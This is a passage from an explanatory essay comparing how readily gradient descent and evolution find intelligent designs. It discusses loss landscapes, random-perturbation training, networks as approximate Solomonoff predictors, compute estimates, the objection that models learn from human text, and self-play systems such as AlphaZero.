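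Real networks have much more complicated loss functions, and for decades many researchers expected gradient descent to get stuck at poor local minima, where every small change makes the loss worse. *Loss landscapes and understanding deep learning* (2023) argues that large networks have almost no such points, because nearly every point where the slope is zero is a saddle point, where at least one direction still leads down. A rough calculation makes this plausible. If each of 1,000 directions independently had an even chance of curving up or down, only one in 2^1000 zero-slope points would curve up in every direction and so be a local minimum. The calculation is rough because the directions in a real network aren't independent.

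Some fairly common targets are practically impossible to find by training, including the parity functions that can't evolve in Valiant's model. For example, a network with 100 inputs and about 10,000 weights can compute the parity of a particular 50 of those inputs. Such a network needs far fewer essential bits than a language model, but gradient descent practically never finds it from a random start, because the slopes contain almost no information about which inputs matter.

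The success of gradient descent is weak evidence about how easily evolution could find intelligence. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and evolution has nothing like backpropagation to show which of a million genetic changes would help. Trained networks show that rare designs can be easy for engineers to find, but the same kind of design may have been much harder for evolution to reach.

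The starting point also makes an enormous difference. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added small random changes to the weights of language models that had already trained on large amounts of text. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = Pr[ score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m ]

where θ is the model's weights, ε is a random change and m is the required improvement on some task. In models with between 0.5 and 32 billion weights, this density rose steadily with size. Around a small model useful changes were very rare, while around a large one they made up a substantial share of the neighbourhood. Most of them were specialised. A change that improved arithmetic, for example, might make the model worse at chemistry.

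Gan and Isola used this to train models by guessing. In a typical run, they made 5,000 randomly changed copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a set of training problems and had those 50 vote on each answer. With the same amount of training computation, this mostly matched or beat the usual methods on models of up to 8 billion weights. But answering a question takes 50 times as much computation, and part of the gain came from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning. A follow-up, *Iterative RandOpt*, put a 7-billion-weight model through repeated rounds of guessing, voting and merging the best copies into one model, and reached 92.9% on a set of school mathematics problems.

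They reproduced the effect in a tiny network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without earlier training, none of 1,000 random changes to the network produced good predictions of a straight line. After training on several kinds of curve, some of the changes did. After training only on straight lines, the network was already so accurate that random changes couldn't improve it. Duplicated genes similarly give evolution a starting point from which useful changes are easier to find.

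### Networks as approximate universal predictors

Training can also produce something close to Bayesian inference without anyone programming it. Suppose half of all training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that always lands heads. After three heads, the always-heads coin is eight times as likely as the fair one, so the correct probability of another head is 17/18, or about 94%. A network trained to predict the next toss minimizes its average loss by giving exactly this probability, so training pushes it towards the Bayesian answer.

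The same reasoning applies to any mixture of sources. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by Grau-Moya and colleagues, tries to approximate Solomonoff induction by training networks on sequences generated by random programs running on universal computers. The researchers limited the programs' length and running time to keep the work feasible. Their results suggested that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data. Running the programs, the slow part of time-bounded induction, happens during training, and the trained network makes each prediction with a fixed amount of computation.

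This method reaches the ideal only if training finds the best possible predictor, and real training never does. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much the remaining gap matters. Suppose a predictor's total expected loss over the training mixture is η bits above the minimum. On a particular source with prior weight w, its total squared error is at most of the order of

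log₂(1/w) + η/w

The first term is the ideal predictor's bound, and the second comes from imperfect training. If η is only 0.01 bits and w is 2^(−20), the first term is 20 and the second is about 10,000. If w is 2^(−100), the second is about 10^28. Li and Teng prove that for infinitely many sources, some predictor with a gap this small does make errors of this order. But the extra error, averaged over sources in proportion to their weight, is only of the order of η.

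The worst case is easy to construct. Suppose a certain opening occurs in one training sequence in a million. A predictor that guesses blindly for the next 10,000 steps after this opening adds at most 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits to its average loss. Correcting the fault would therefore barely reduce the training loss, but the predictor would guess blindly for 10,000 steps on any source that always begins this way.

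The problem is manageable if no source is much more common in use than it was in training. If none is more than C times as common, the error is of the order of log₂ C + C × η, which is about 20 when C = 1,000 and η = 0.01. Li and Teng suggest that the gap between average and worst cases helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks and badly in rare situations. The theorem is also a reason for developers to add artificial training examples of rare but important tasks.

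Even the average-case result doesn't make a network a universal predictor. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's earlier conclusion that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. The paper's own ideal predictor, which learns its prior from many datasets, is just as uncomputable. If secure ciphers exist, no feasible network can predict every fast process. A language model at best approximates Bayesian prediction over the kinds of text it trained on, a much smaller but far more useful range than all programs.

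### Current systems and the cost of evolution

The best networks now handle some problems that they haven't seen before. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The test consists of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. That score used the Standard harness, which connects every developer's model to the test in the same way. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The foundation did not claim that this amounts to general intelligence.

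As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra estimates that all the brains in evolutionary history performed about 10^41, or 200 trillion times as many. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run, but even if these took a thousand times as much computing as the final run, the total would still be about 11 orders of magnitude below Cotra's estimate for evolution.

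A single lifetime is a closer comparison. If a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, a common but very uncertain estimate, it performs about 10^24 in 30 years. The training run would have used as much computing as 500 brains do over those 30 years. So engineers have built very capable systems with far less computing than blindly repeating evolution would need.

The developers of language models started with trillions of words by intelligent authors, whereas evolution had no examples of intelligent behaviour to start from. The comparison therefore relies on a false assumption that the two searches started from similar places.

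### The objection from human text

Everything language models do is compatible with Hard Intelligence. On this view, evolution found a workable algorithm through enormous luck, people used it to write books, articles and computer code, and networks learned to reproduce the results. The networks could do this with little search because the data already contained what they had to learn.

Research on random changes to weights strengthens this objection. Gan and Isola found that useful changes were common only around models that had already trained on a large body of text. Trial and error from random weights would still face the original odds. Developers now improve language models through trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and some of the resulting skills may go beyond the human text the models trained on. But training on that text may do the part of the search that would otherwise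 be infeasible.

Language models also need far more text than people do. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person who hears 10 million words a year has heard 200 million by the age of 20, tens of thousands of times fewer. Newborn brains may contain a much more efficient learning method that engineers haven't found. If so, the large supply of human-written text may be making up for its absence. The design of neural networks also draws on biology, since researchers based the first artificial neurons loosely on real ones.

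Text records what people concluded and some of their reasoning, but not the process in the brain that produced it. Nobody wrote down the weights a network needs to continue an unfamiliar argument or fix an unfamiliar program. Gradient descent had to find a mechanism that can do these things, starting from random weights and a fairly short training program. That search could have failed, and the broad conclusion van Rooij and colleagues drew from the Ingenia theorem implies that it should fail at human complexity.

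The evidence on Squark's conjecture is mixed. Language models have become much more capable without the reverse-engineering of the brain that Squark expected. But the conjecture also allows for missing information that is available only from brains, and language models learn from text that human brains produced. They are strong evidence that engineers can find capable programs on a planet that already has intelligent inhabitants, but much weaker evidence about how easily intelligence arises on a planet without any.

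### Learning without human examples

Systems that learn without human examples are better evidence on that point. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi this way. It started with random weights and the rules of each game, played against itself and adjusted its network to predict which moves its search would favour and who would win. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Through self-play, it also found openings that people had taken centuries to develop.

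Human designers still supplied the network's architecture and a method for searching through possible moves. They also had unusually favourable conditions, because the rules provide a perfect simulator, every game ends with a clear result, and a copy of the program is always an opponent of about the right strength. Self-play therefore creates the smooth slope that Non-hard Intelligence requires. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned to predict the relevant effects of its moves, so its search didn't have to rely on the rules. It also learned to play dozens of Atari video games, but it still needed a game to practise on and a score to improve.

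AlphaZero's skill is also extremely narrow. The network trained on chess can't play Go or hold a conversation. The learning method is more general, since it worked for three games, but each game needed a separate training run. Like Deep Blue, each trained network would score poorly on Legg and Hutter's measure.

Strong programs of this kind can even fail within their own game. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program that also learned mainly by playing itself. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by setting up positions that KataGo misjudged, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. Mistakes in positions that almost never occur in training hardly affect the average result, and Li and Teng's theorem describes a similar weakness in predictors.

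Random programs can also supply training data without human examples, and they cover a far wider range than any game. If a network reached broad, human-level competence after training only on their output, it would almost completely answer the objection that networks get their abilities from human text. The networks in *Learning Universal Predictors* learned to predict sequences, which falls far short of that competence. No published system has yet acquired language or broad practical reasoning without learning from human examples.
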